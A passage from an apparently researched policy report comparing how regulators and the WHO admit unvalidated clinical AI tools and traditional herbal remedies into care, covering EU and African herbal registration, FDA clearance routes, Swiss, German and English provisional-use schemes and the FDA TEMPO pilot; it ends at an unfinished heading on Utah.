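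A vendor's interest in selling a sepsis predictor differs from a people's interest in keeping its healers. A government that outlaws the healers takes something from the people, but a hospital that declines to buy the predictor takes nothing from the vendor, which still owns its code.

Traditional medicine is also a business, which complicates the contrast with AI tools. The technical brief by WHO and ITU cites estimates that the market in traditional Chinese medicine is worth $122.4 billion and Australia's herbal industry nearly $4 billion. A supplement manufacturer does not gain a village healer's rights by selling the same plant, so in this respect it is like an AI vendor.

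Some software does belong to communities. First Nations communities in Manitoba, Canada, use a data-collection app called Our Data Indigenous, and each community controls its own data. A community that built a health assistant with the same control would have a claim to run it that Epic does not have. But a right to use something without interference doesn't oblige public hospitals to provide it, as the EU pointed out about healing rituals.

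For most clinical AI, concerns about rights weigh against the vendor. The WHO noted in its May 2023 statement that developers may train language models on data whose owners never agreed to that use. The WHO and ITU add that companies could use AI to turn traditional knowledge into products without paying the people it came from.

### Discovery

Artemisinin is the standard example of a discovery from traditional medicine, and Abdul‐Samed and colleagues call it perhaps the most consequential validation of a traditional treatment in modern times. They also say that most traditional remedies lack such well-established evidence. The hope of finding another artemisinin is a reason to run trials, but not to pay for untested plants in the meantime, because researchers learn very little from routine use without a comparison group.

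This argument is somewhat stronger for AI, because live use reveals things about software that laboratory testing misses. At Penda, AI Consult slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once, a problem nobody had seen before the launch. Unexpectedly, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, while it barely changed among those who could not. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them.

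They could draw that conclusion only because half the clinicians worked without visible alerts. If Penda had switched the tool on for everyone, the same fall could have resulted from a change in the season's illnesses or in the model's instructions. The prospect of discovery is therefore a reason to use an AI tool in live care as part of a study, but it gives a hospital little reason to install one without a comparison group.

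### What the WHO says about AI

The WHO has addressed AI directly, so there is no need to infer its position from its policy on traditional medicine. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health set out six principles: autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency, accountability, equity, and responsiveness and sustainability. They apply to every kind of AI tool but do not specify how much evidence a hospital needs before using one.

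The WHO's statement of May 2023 was more specific. It warned that "precipitous adoption of untested systems" could lead health workers into errors, harm patients and erode trust in AI. It proposed that "clear evidence of benefit be measured" before language models came into widespread use in routine care, whether by individuals, care providers or health system administrators. This is the closest the WHO has come to ruling on unvalidated assistants.

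In October 2023 the WHO followed with advice for regulators, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises as 18 recommendations in six areas. The advice covers a product's whole life, including validation for its intended use. According to AABB (2023), an association for transfusion medicine, the WHO complained that developers and health systems were deploying AI tools "sometimes without a full understanding of how they may perform". But in the same advice the WHO stressed getting appropriate systems quickly to those who need them. In the accompanying release, reproduced by the World Federation of Neurology (2023), the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, spoke of AI's promise in treating cancer and detecting tuberculosis.

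The WHO first published its guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images and other data as well as text, as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024). It contains over 40 recommendations for governments, companies and health care providers, and covers uses such as patients investigating their own symptoms, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. Among other things, it calls on governments to use laws and regulations to set requirements for these models whatever the risk or benefit involved, according to UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) dates the latest edition to 2025 and treats it as one of three documents that structure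 the WHO's current policy.

One of the WHO's doubts is out of date. Its abstract for the guidance, reproduced in MEDBOX's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, describes it as "not yet proven" that these models can accomplish a wide range of tasks. They clearly can, since AI Consult, which runs on a general-purpose model with written instructions, gave mostly sound advice across the whole of primary care. It is still not known whether patients end up healthier.

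In 2026 the emphasis moved to institutions. WHO/Europe published the conclusions of a five-week online discussion among people from 105 countries. The participants wanted to judge progress by readiness to govern AI rather than by speed, and accepted that a health system must sometimes delay or reject a tool, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. Their views are not necessarily the WHO's formal position. A WHO discussion paper released in June (WHO, 2026) concerns AI in policy-making, so it does not change the advice on clinical tools.

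### Whether the WHO is stricter on AI than on remedies

The WHO applies much the same standard of proof in both fields. In its 2023 statement on language models and its strategy on traditional medicine, it asks for evidence first but doesn't define how much is enough.

The WHO is stricter about AI in that its May 2023 statement also covers people who consult a chatbot on their own, whereas it has never asked the public to avoid herbalists until trials are complete. It also made integration one of the four objectives of its traditional medicine strategy, while most of its statements on AI combine encouragement with a warning about haste. However, the WHO runs a joint initiative with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and WIPO whose mission includes putting AI into use in health systems.

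There is a reasonable case for treating AI tools and traditional medicine differently. In 2023 language models had been in wide public use for only months, so a call for caution could still affect how health systems adopted them. Herbal medicine had been in use for centuries, and such a call would not have reversed that. A flaw in a popular model also recurs in every clinic that uses it, whereas a healer's mistakes affect only that healer's patients. Only the first of these reasons weakens as chatbots become common.

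The WHO therefore doesn't support a hospital that wants to use an unvalidated assistant for all its patients. Its direct advice on language models is less permissive than the example governments have set with herbal medicines. The word "widespread" in that advice leaves room for limited use, and Penda's rollout qualifies because the company had ethical approval, monitored for harm and kept a comparison group.

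### AI within traditional medicine

The WHO and the ITU published their technical brief in 2025, with contributions from WIPO and funding from India's Ministry of Ayush, which oversees ayurveda and other traditional systems. The brief describes software for a field in which many treatments are unproven, so a tool can fail because either the software or the medicine behind it is wrong.

Uncertainty about an AI tool is easiest to separate from uncertainty about a remedy in plant identification. An Indian system that recognises medicinal plants from photographs of their leaves is 93.3% accurate, and a botanist can check its answers, but this does not establish whether the plants cure anything. The brief also describes a study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which researchers asked villagers which plants they used for influenza, then simulated how compounds from those plants bind to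 their targets. WHO and ITU present this as validating traditional uses. A simulation can suggest which plants deserve a trial, but it involves no patients' records, so it does not meet even the lowest level of validation used for clinical tools.

Diagnostic tools are harder to validate. WHO and ITU suggest that AI could make traditional examinations of the pulse and tongue more objective, and that software could recommend treatments from classical texts or help decide whether traditional medicine or biomedicine suits a patient better. Developers would naturally test these programs against expert practitioners. But a program could agree with the practitioners every time and still be useless if their diagnostic categories do not predict which treatment will help. It would then recommend ineffective treatments more consistently and to more people. Validation therefore requires one study of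 whether the software matches the practitioners and another of whether their patients do better than they would with other care.

WHO and ITU recognise part of this problem. They call the lack of benchmarks the most relevant risk in developing these tools, and they warn that poor data on traditional medicine may lead models to make inaccurate statements. They want developers to ask at the outset whether AI can solve the problem, and they call for contingency plans to phase a system out if monitoring for harm proves inadequate. They are less careful in suggesting that, where research is scarce, AI could generate synthetic data for preliminary testing or find trends in anecdotes collected from patients and practitioners. Synthetic records reproduce the assumptions of the data or model that produced them, so they cannot show whether a remedy works, and anecdotes come mainly from people who noticed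 something they thought worth reporting.

Few governments are equipped to oversee both traditional medicine and AI. In the WHO's African Region, 41 of 47 member states had a national policy on traditional medicine in 2018, but according to the brief, only eight have any regulation or initiative on AI, and three have a policy initiative on AI in health. A government in Kenya or Ghana is therefore more likely to have rules for herbal remedies than for a chatbot that recommends them. Europe has the opposite gap, with 42 of 53 states active on AI and 11 with a policy on traditional medicine.

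## Entry into care without trial evidence

Regulators that admit a remedy without trial evidence still require a substitute, usually a long record of use. Regulators of medical software also accept substitutes, and in the United States the most common is similarity to a device already on the market. The second premise of the argument from precedent, that conditions limit harm and produce evidence, depends partly on how well these substitutes distinguish safe products from dangerous ones.

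### Traditional-use registration in the EU

To sell a medicine in the EU, a company must normally submit results from safety tests and clinical trials. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/24/EC* (2004) created a simpler route for herbal products, called traditional-use registration. The applicant uses documents or expert testimony to show that people have used the product, or one that corresponds to it, as a medicine for at least 30 years, including at least 15 in the EU. Those years count even if no authority licensed the product at the time. If a product has less than 15 years of use in the EU, the national regulator can still register it after referring it to a European committee of herbal experts.

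Besides having been used for thirty years, the product must be one that people swallow, inhale or apply to the body, at a specified strength and dose. It must also be for a complaint they can treat without a doctor's diagnosis, prescription or monitoring. These rules exclude a herbal injection or a herbal tea for cancer. The company must test the product's quality and supply a review of the published safety data with an expert's report. The regulator can ask for more safety data, and it must refuse a product that could be harmful in normal use.

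According to the news site EUbusiness, the company does not have to supply the safety tests and clinical trials required for full authorisation. Efficacy only has to be plausible based on long-standing use and experience. In return, the packaging and every advertisement must state that the product's use is "exclusively based upon long-standing use", and the leaflet must tell people to see a doctor if their symptoms persist.

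The Directive does not allow this route for products that already meet the requirements for full authorisation, but it also does not require companies to gather strong evidence after registration. A company that is content to sell a registered cold remedy has little reason to run a trial, because trials are expensive and a failed one could undermine the claim that the herb plausibly works.

### Registration in the WHO African Region

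The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Guidelines for Registration of Traditional Medicines in the WHO African Region* (2004) offer national regulators a model with four categories:

1. Remedies that a healer prepares for an individual patient. Regulators do not control these directly, but the healer should have a registered practice.
2. Remedies that a community knows well and can get free of charge, but that somebody might sell.
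3. Remedies developed through research, with safety and efficacy based on standard scientific and clinical studies.
4. Imported remedies, which should already have a registration in their country of origin.

In the first two categories, long use is accepted as evidence of both safety and efficacy, though the definitions give no minimum number of years. A remedy from any category must meet minimum requirements once it goes on the market. A draft standard, *African Traditional Medicine* (2015), has four similar categories.

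The minimum requirements also rely on long use. If there are no published toxicity studies, the risk assessment is based on documented experience. Toxicity studies are mandatory if there is a known risk, and the applicant should submit toxicity data if long use can't be documented or safety is in doubt. Reports from doctors, healers or patients may be enough to show efficacy, depending on the condition. A new use for a familiar plant needs clinical evidence.

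The guidelines warn that chronic poisoning may have gone unrecognised even with remedies in long use. This was a serious problem in 2004, because most countries in the region had no system for monitoring the side effects of conventional medicines, let alone herbal ones. A regulator might have had no reports of harm only because nobody was collecting them. Some countries have since added checks. Nigeria and Uganda, for example, monitor herbal products for two years after approval.

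### What a record of use can show

If a remedy has been used *n* times without serious harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the risk of such harm at about 3/*n* per use. The rule assumes that each use carries the same small chance *p* of serious harm, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses without serious harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*). The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the limit, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

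After 10,000 uses without serious harm, the upper limit on the risk is 3 in 10,000. A risk that size is small for one patient, but it would mean 300 injuries if a million people each took the remedy once.

The EU requires 30 years of use, but the rule depends on the number of uses. If 50 people a year took a herb once each for 30 years and none came to harm, the limit would be 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. With 100,000 people a year, it would be 1 in a million. Both herbs would meet the 30-year requirement. Repeated use by the same people also adds less evidence of safety than the rule suggests, since somebody who tolerated a herb last week will probably tolerate it this week.

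The calculation also assumes that people would notice a harm, attribute it to the remedy and record it. If this happens for only a fraction *d* of harms, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). If only one harm in 100 is recorded, 10,000 apparently safe uses are compatible with a true risk of 3 in 100. Healers will probably connect a rash with a herb taken an hour earlier, but they are much less likely to connect kidney failure or cancer with one taken years before. This is why aristolochic acid, a plant toxin that causes both, went unrecognised for so long. An increase in a harm that is already common is also hard to notice. If a herb raised the yearly number of heart attacks from 10 to 12 per 1,000 users, no healer would notice.

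Long use is even weaker evidence that a remedy works. Colds and mild stomach upsets usually get better without treatment, so a useless remedy for them will have satisfied users for centuries. The European Parliament and Council limited registration to complaints that need no doctor, which reduced the damage an ineffective product can do. But for many of these complaints, everyday experience can't distinguish a good remedy from a useless one.

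In the first study of AI Consult at the Penda clinics in Nairobi, clinicians had the tool in 20,589 visits, and none of the safety reports that staff filed described harm caused by its advice. If staff reported every such harm, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 1.5 harms per 10,000 visits. However, fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. If staff could have learned of only 40% of harms, the limit would be 3.6 per 10,000, and higher if they failed to recognise some of those.

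### Emergency use and Covid-Organics

The WHO has a stricter rule for unproven treatments in emergencies. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, doctors had no proven drug, and a WHO ethics panel accepted that they could offer experimental ones. The WHO's 2016 guidance on ethics in outbreaks set conditions for this practice, known as monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions (MEURI).

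MEURI applies only when no proven treatment exists and nobody can start a trial immediately. Scientific advisers must judge, from at least laboratory or animal data, that the likely benefits justify the risks. The health authorities and an ethics committee must approve the use, and patients must consent. Doctors must then monitor and share the results. When the WHO revised the rule in 2022, it emphasised that emergency use should give way to a clinical trial as soon as possible.

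On 20 April 2020, President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar announced on television that Covid-Organics, a drink made from an *Artemisia* plant that yields artemisinin, could prevent and cure COVID-19. He ordered its distribution to families across the country, and Madagascar sent supplies to at least ten other African countries that year. Researchers had tested the drink on fewer than 20 people over three weeks. Even if 20 people had taken it and none had been harmed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of harm would have been about 14%.

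The plant's long history of use could not make up for the missing data, because COVID-19 was a new disease. Under the 2004 African guidelines, a new medicine that uses a traditional plant for a new purpose should have clinical evidence, so Covid-Organics fell short of the region's ordinary standard for herbal medicines as well as the emergency one. Scientists also warned that widespread use of *Artemisia* could help malaria parasites become resistant to artemisinin, which could harm people who never had COVID-19.

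The WHO warned against untested remedies, then offered to help with research. Its expert panel for Africa endorsed a protocol for trials of herbal COVID-19 treatments, according to IOL's *WHO Africa expert panel endorses protocol for Covid-19 herbal medicine clinical trials*. Under the protocol, a board would review safety data at set points and could recommend stopping a trial. If a product proved safe and effective, the WHO would recommend fast-tracked, large-scale local manufacturing. Madagascar opened a factory for a capsule version of its herbal drink in October 2020, before any such result. In July 2021, the WHO announced the completion of a phase 3 trial, the large type that normally precedes approval. No public trial data support the drink, and in 2022 the WHO still did not recommend it.

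A hospital could rarely use MEURI to justify an unvalidated AI tool. For example, patients with suspected sepsis already have doctors who can diagnose it and antibiotics that treat it, and a hospital with electronic records can usually start by running a new predictor without showing clinicians its output. An AI assistant for a district with no clinicians during an epidemic would be a better candidate, but it would still need ethical approval, consent and a plan for a trial.

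### Clearance by resemblance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI tools. Most reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares the product with a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and must either use the same technology or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness.

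The maker usually uses technical tests to support the comparison, such as measuring an image reader's accuracy on stored scans. It does not have to show from first principles that patients benefit. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, after which it can serve as a predicate itself. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which typically requires independent clinical evidence.

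By September 2026, the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, an advisory firm for the drug industry. There were 335 authorisations in 2025, up from 226 in 2023. In data up to 2023, 96.7% of the devices came through 510(k), 2.9% through De Novo and 0.4% through premarket approval. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported almost the same share for 510(k) in an earlier count, with 1,195 of 1,247 devices. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. A study of three decades of authorisations found few devices for many specialties that account for much of American clinical work, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

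The published evidence behind these devices is thin. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 of them that found data from a randomised trial for only 1.6% and patients' health outcomes for fewer than 1%. The true shares could be higher, because the FDA's public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. Some devices also do not need a randomised trial. Software that measures kidney volume on a scan may only need to be accurate, but a program that decides which patients a radiologist sees first can affect who gets treated in time.

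As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. US hospitals that use generative AI assistants are therefore using software that has not been through the FDA's device review.

### Decision-support software that skips review

Some software can avoid device review lawfully. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a device if they meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

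1. The program does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a discharge summary, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

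The FDA revised its reading of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January, which is the current one. The main change concerns programs that give a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such a program was a device, whereas one that offered several options could escape review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA still considers a single specific directive to fail the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, it does not intend to enforce the device rules. It illustrates the boundary with pairs of examples:

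| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA continues to oversee the software |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
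| Drafts a diagnostic summary from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The third criterion no longer excludes urgent decisions automatically, but the fourth still does. The FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. By that reasoning, a sepsis alert would normally count as a device, because it is meant to make staff act quickly.

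An assistant that comments on a doctor's notes is harder to classify. It might meet all four criteria if it draws on recognised guidelines and shows its reasoning. If nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources, it would be regulated as a device, based on the FDA's examples. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device whatever its sources, although other policies may exempt some of it from enforcement.

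For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including any results from clinical studies. This guidance is not binding, and the agency does not check exempt products before sale. The arrangement works only if clinicians notice bad advice. Arnold & Porter note that the 6 January revision of the guidance removed the discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily.

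The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists a document of the same name among existing policies and links to the version published by an international forum of regulators.

### The EU's rules for medical AI

EU device law has no broad exemption like the American one. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs certification by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess devices. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation, which can draw on its own studies, published research or data from an equivalent device, so resemblance to another device can supply part of the evidence in Europe too. As with the certified radiology products surveyed in 2023, the public can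 see this evidence only if someone publishes it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most medical AI that needs assessment by a notified body. These duties cover risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy, but none requires a clinical trial. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. In late 2026, device law therefore still largely determines whether a medical AI tool may go on sale in the EU.

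Legislators argued over whether the duties should apply directly to medical devices. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that a proposal to move devices to another part of the Act would leave them with the high-risk label but without meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains that manufacturers wanted a single route through device law. The final compromise instead left medical AI subject to both laws, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

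That outcome may not last. The European Commission can limit the AI Act's application where another law already contains equivalent requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin, to clarify how. The Commission also proposed a simpler device law in December 2025, after an evaluation concluded that the current rules cause unnecessary costs and delay patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has kept most of that proposal.

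### A history of use compared with resemblance

A history of use is evidence about the product itself, even if it was badly recorded. Resemblance to an earlier product, the predicate, provides only indirect evidence, and its value depends on what people knew about the predicate. If the predicate was itself admitted because it resembled a still older device, the chain of comparisons can go back through several products without reaching a study of patients' health. The last device may also differ considerably from the first, even if each is similar to the one before it.

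Traditional-use registration also lets a company rely on the history of a similar "corresponding product". The European Parliament and Council require the two products to have the same active ingredients, equivalent strength and dose, and the same or a similar purpose and way of taking them. It is reasonable to expect similar effects from the same ingredients at an equivalent dose. Two AI programs, however, can share an intended use and an average accuracy yet make mistakes on different patients, because their developers trained them on different data. Similarity is therefore a weaker guide for software than for herbs, even though American regulators rely on it much more for software.

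A record of use could, in principle, be more informative for AI than for herbs. A hospital's computers can store every score with the time, the patient's data and the outcome, which a village healer can't do. Cases also accumulate quickly. The four-system study of Epic's second sepsis model covered more than 227,000 visits. If an easily recognised harm never occurred in that many visits, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1.3 in 100,000. But a patient whose sepsis the software missed looks just like one whose doctors were slow to diagnose it. The hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the tool to see whether it had made such delays more common. The record would also count only for the version that produced it, so most AI tools could not build up a record of anything like 30 years.

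The AI route requires more evidence that a product works than the herbal route does. A cleared image reader has usually passed some test of accuracy, while a registered herbal remedy may have only a plausible tradition behind it. The EU's herbal rules compensate by restricting what companies can sell the remedy for and requiring them to state on the package that its use rests on tradition. Clearance by resemblance is not limited to minor complaints, and cleared software reads scans for cancer and stroke. A hospital that applied the EU's herbal conditions to unvalidated AI would tell users that nobody had tested whether it helps, and would confine it to tasks in which a mistake does little damage. Those conditions would allow a tool that suggests plainer wording for a leaflet but not a sepsis alarm.

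## Research as a condition of use

Confining a product to minor complaints limits the harm it can do but doesn't show whether it works. Some health systems let patients use an unproven treatment or software for a fixed period, provided that somebody studies it. Switzerland tried this with complementary medicine, and Germany, England and the United States are now trying it with software. The argument from precedent assumes that such conditions limit harm and produce evidence. They can do both only if somebody does the research and use ends if the results are bad or never arrive.

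### Five therapies on trial in Switzerland

Everyone in Switzerland must buy basic health insurance, and the interior ministry decides which treatments it pays for. In July 1998 it decided to cover five complementary therapies from 1 July 1999 to 30 June 2005. They were homeopathy, herbal medicine, traditional Chinese medicine, neural therapy (injections of local anaesthetic at specific points) and anthroposophic medicine, which combines modern and homeopathic drugs with physical and artistic therapies. Insurers paid only when a doctor with a recognised certificate gave the treatment. Cover would continue after 2005 only if the therapies proved effective, suitable and cost-effective, the three tests in Swiss insurance law.

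The government set up a research programme to inform the decision. One part looked at practice in Switzerland, including how many people used the therapies, which doctors offered them, what they cost and how patients fared. The researchers could not answer the last and most important of these questions because of problems with method and time. The other part reviewed international studies and led to a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, which compared placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy with trials of conventional medicine and found homeopathy's results compatible with a placebo effect. After six years of insurance coverage, the evaluation of the five therapies as a group was inconclusive.

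In June 2005 the interior minister, Pascal Couchepin, ended the cover. According to Swissinfo's *Alternative medicine catches a cold*, the ministry said the therapies had failed all three legal tests. The deadline had worked as intended, since treatments without adequate evidence lost their funding when the period ran out. But the government announced the decision before the programme's international review board had examined the final draft, so supporters of the therapies could argue that ministers had not waited for the science.

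Campaigners who wanted insurance cover for complementary medicine restored took the matter to Swiss voters. Zeus News' *Alternative therapies are put to the test* reports that on 17 May 2009, 67% approved a constitutional article on complementary medicine, by 1.28 million votes to 632,000. The article, quoted in NAFKAM's *Switzerland*, requires the federal government and the cantons to take complementary medicine into account within their powers. It doesn't mention insurance, and it left the three legal tests in place. In December 2009 a federal commission advised that the therapies still did not meet them.

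In January 2011 the ministry nevertheless announced that it would restore the cover for a second provisional period, from 2012 through 2017, during which scientific evaluations would determine whether to make it permanent, according to the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. In 2016, with more than a year of that period left, the ministry concluded that providing the required proof was "impossible", according to The Optimist Daily (2016). It gave the therapies the benefit of the doubt and planned to put them on the same footing as conventional medicine by May 2017, according to Swissinfo. Swissinfo's list of the five therapies included acupuncture but not neural therapy.

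The government confirmed the change in 2017. According to FHT's *Complementary medicine in Switzerland now a mandatory health insurance service* (2017), two Swiss associations that promote complementary medicine welcomed the decision as an acknowledgement that such treatment met the legal requirements on effectiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own finding a year earlier. Lack of proof had ended the cover in 2005, and no decisive new evidence had appeared by 2017. The government restored it anyway because a popular vote had taken place in between.

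Voters are entitled to pay for treatments they value, and Swissinfo's *Why alternative therapies are covered by health insurance* asks whether the people's will won over science in this case. But once the public has decided to keep a treatment whatever the studies find, its use no longer depends on research. The Federal Office of Public Health has since declined to reassess homeopathy, saying a full review would cost too much and take too long. World Radio Switzerland reports that about a third of insured people use such treatments each year, at a cost of about 18 million Swiss francs. The same reasoning would exempt many AI tools from review, since the model behind Penda's AI Consult costs only a few cents per patient. However, according to the office's *Inpatient anthroposophic complex treatment*, it has commissioned an assessment of whether that hospital treatment works, is safe and is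 worth its cost.

### Germany's provisional list of health apps

German doctors can prescribe certain health apps, known as DiGA, and the public insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices keeps the list of these apps. If a maker has good evidence, its app can be listed permanently right away. If not, the maker can apply for a provisional listing and complete a study while patients use the app. These apps need not contain AI, but they raise the same problem as an unvalidated AI tool, because a company wants to sell software before anyone has shown that it helps.

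An app needs some evidence even for a provisional listing. The app makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2025), disputes that untested apps get in, because makers must first submit data clearly indicating a benefit. The health ministry, the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, reports that more than 200 makers had applied by December 2024, several times the number of apps then on the list. The trial period is one year, but it is often extended to two, according to a Bundestag paper.

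The GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of public insurers, counts the outcomes every year. The table combines figures from one of its reports with figures from the next, as quoted by the medical technology association BVMed. The number of permanent listings in the first column and the number still on trial in the second come from subtraction.

| Apps admitted on a provisional basis | Report for 2024 | Report for 2025 |
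|---|---|---|
| Total since the scheme began | 56 | 60 |
| Became permanent | 26 | 34 |
| Removed | 9 | 16 |
| Still on trial | 21 | 10 |

Of the 50 apps whose trials were over by the later report, 34 kept their listing and 16 lost it. Seven of the 34 kept only part of their original scope. The failure rate has risen, from nine of the first 35 apps to seven of the next 15. One likely reason is that makers with good results finish early, so the later decisions include more apps that needed extra time.

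The scheme has produced strong evidence as well as removals. Makers submitted randomised trials for all the permanently listed apps, according to an analysis cited in Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026). The association has an interest in saying so, but by contrast, very few American AI devices have published data from a randomised trial. App trials do have a weakness, because patients know whether they have been given the app and may report feeling better for that reason alone. Still, a hospital can realistically ask a vendor for a randomised trial within two years.

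The insurers are less satisfied with the prices, which makers set themselves in the first year and which the insurers consider extremely inflated. They can recover some of the money after negotiating a lower price, but meanwhile they are paying for apps that may not work. GKV-Spitzenverband's *DiGA-Bericht gemäß § 33a Absatz 6 SGB V* does acknowledge progress in 2025, when, for the first time, a third of newly listed apps went straight onto the permanent list, and several makers cut their prices while their trials were still running.

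BVMed calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and wants to discuss how far opaque or very demanding requirements have contributed to the failures. It has a point, since an app can lose its listing because its maker ran a poor study, even if patients would have benefited. But the scheme works partly because it treats a missing result like a bad one. If makers could keep their listing by not finishing a study, those with disappointing early data would have an incentive not to finish.

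### Early value assessments in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. In 2022 it introduced early value assessments for technologies that might meet a pressing need but lack the evidence for a full recommendation. Any approval NICE gives for early use is temporary and depends on further research.

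In January 2025 NICE applied this approach to software that looks for broken bones on X-rays in urgent care, where the person reading the image is often not a radiologist. It allowed the NHS to use four products, BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert, and restricted a fifth to research, according to NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures*. The four companies must confirm every year that the research is going as planned. They should submit their results after two years, in early 2027, so that NICE can decide on routine use.

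NICE sensibly wants to compare how accurately urgent care staff detect fractures with and without the software, which is a better guide to patients' care than the software's score alone. During the consultation, one respondent complained that industry-sponsored studies tend to report better results, and asked for an evaluation without industry money. NICE replied by pointing to the comparison it had specified, which does not settle who should fund the evaluation. NICE's plan "is not a study protocol", so the details of the research remain open.

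NICE is inconsistent about whether it would withdraw its guidance if companies failed to meet the conditions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), NICE says it "may" do so, but in *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025), it says it "will". The difference matters to a company deciding whether to fund an expensive study. Even if NICE withdrew its recommendation, a hospital could still use a product that device law allows on the market. NICE (2025) also undertakes to review the guidance if new evidence is likely to change it, but this does little to address cases where a company produces no evidence.

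Software carries the added risk that a product will leave the market before research on it is finished. NICE allowed five products in a similar assessment of AI that spots spinal fractures on scans taken for other reasons. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection* advises checking, before starting research on a product, whether it is likely to remain on the British market with its maker's support.

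### TEMPO in the United States

In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). A maker of a digital device for a chronic condition can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement to get authorisation before sale. The exemption can also extend to the rules on informed consent and ethical review of research, according to the legal news site Mondaq. It applies only when the device is used in care under ACCESS, a payment scheme within Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. ACCESS pays for measurable improvements in patients' health instead of for each service.

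The FDA plans to choose up to about ten participants in each of four clinical areas. It considers the risk to patients, whether there is a reasonable expectation of benefit, and the maker's plans for collecting data. On 22 July 2026 it named the first participant, Dexcom, whose Glucose Health Program monitors metabolism and nutrition and gives patients tailored guidance, some of it from AI. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these uses.

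Dexcom must collect and report data from real use, but the July announcements mention neither a comparison group nor a deadline for showing a benefit. The lack of a comparison could be a serious problem. Suppose people join the program after a high blood sugar reading. Many would have a lower reading next time even if they did nothing, because a high result is partly chance. Others would improve because the result frightened them into eating better. A scheme that pays for improvement would pay for both kinds, and the data would make the program look effective. Medicare holds records on similar patients outside ACCESS, so the two agencies could make a comparison, though patients who join may be more motivated than those who don't.

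### Utah's agreement on prescription renewals

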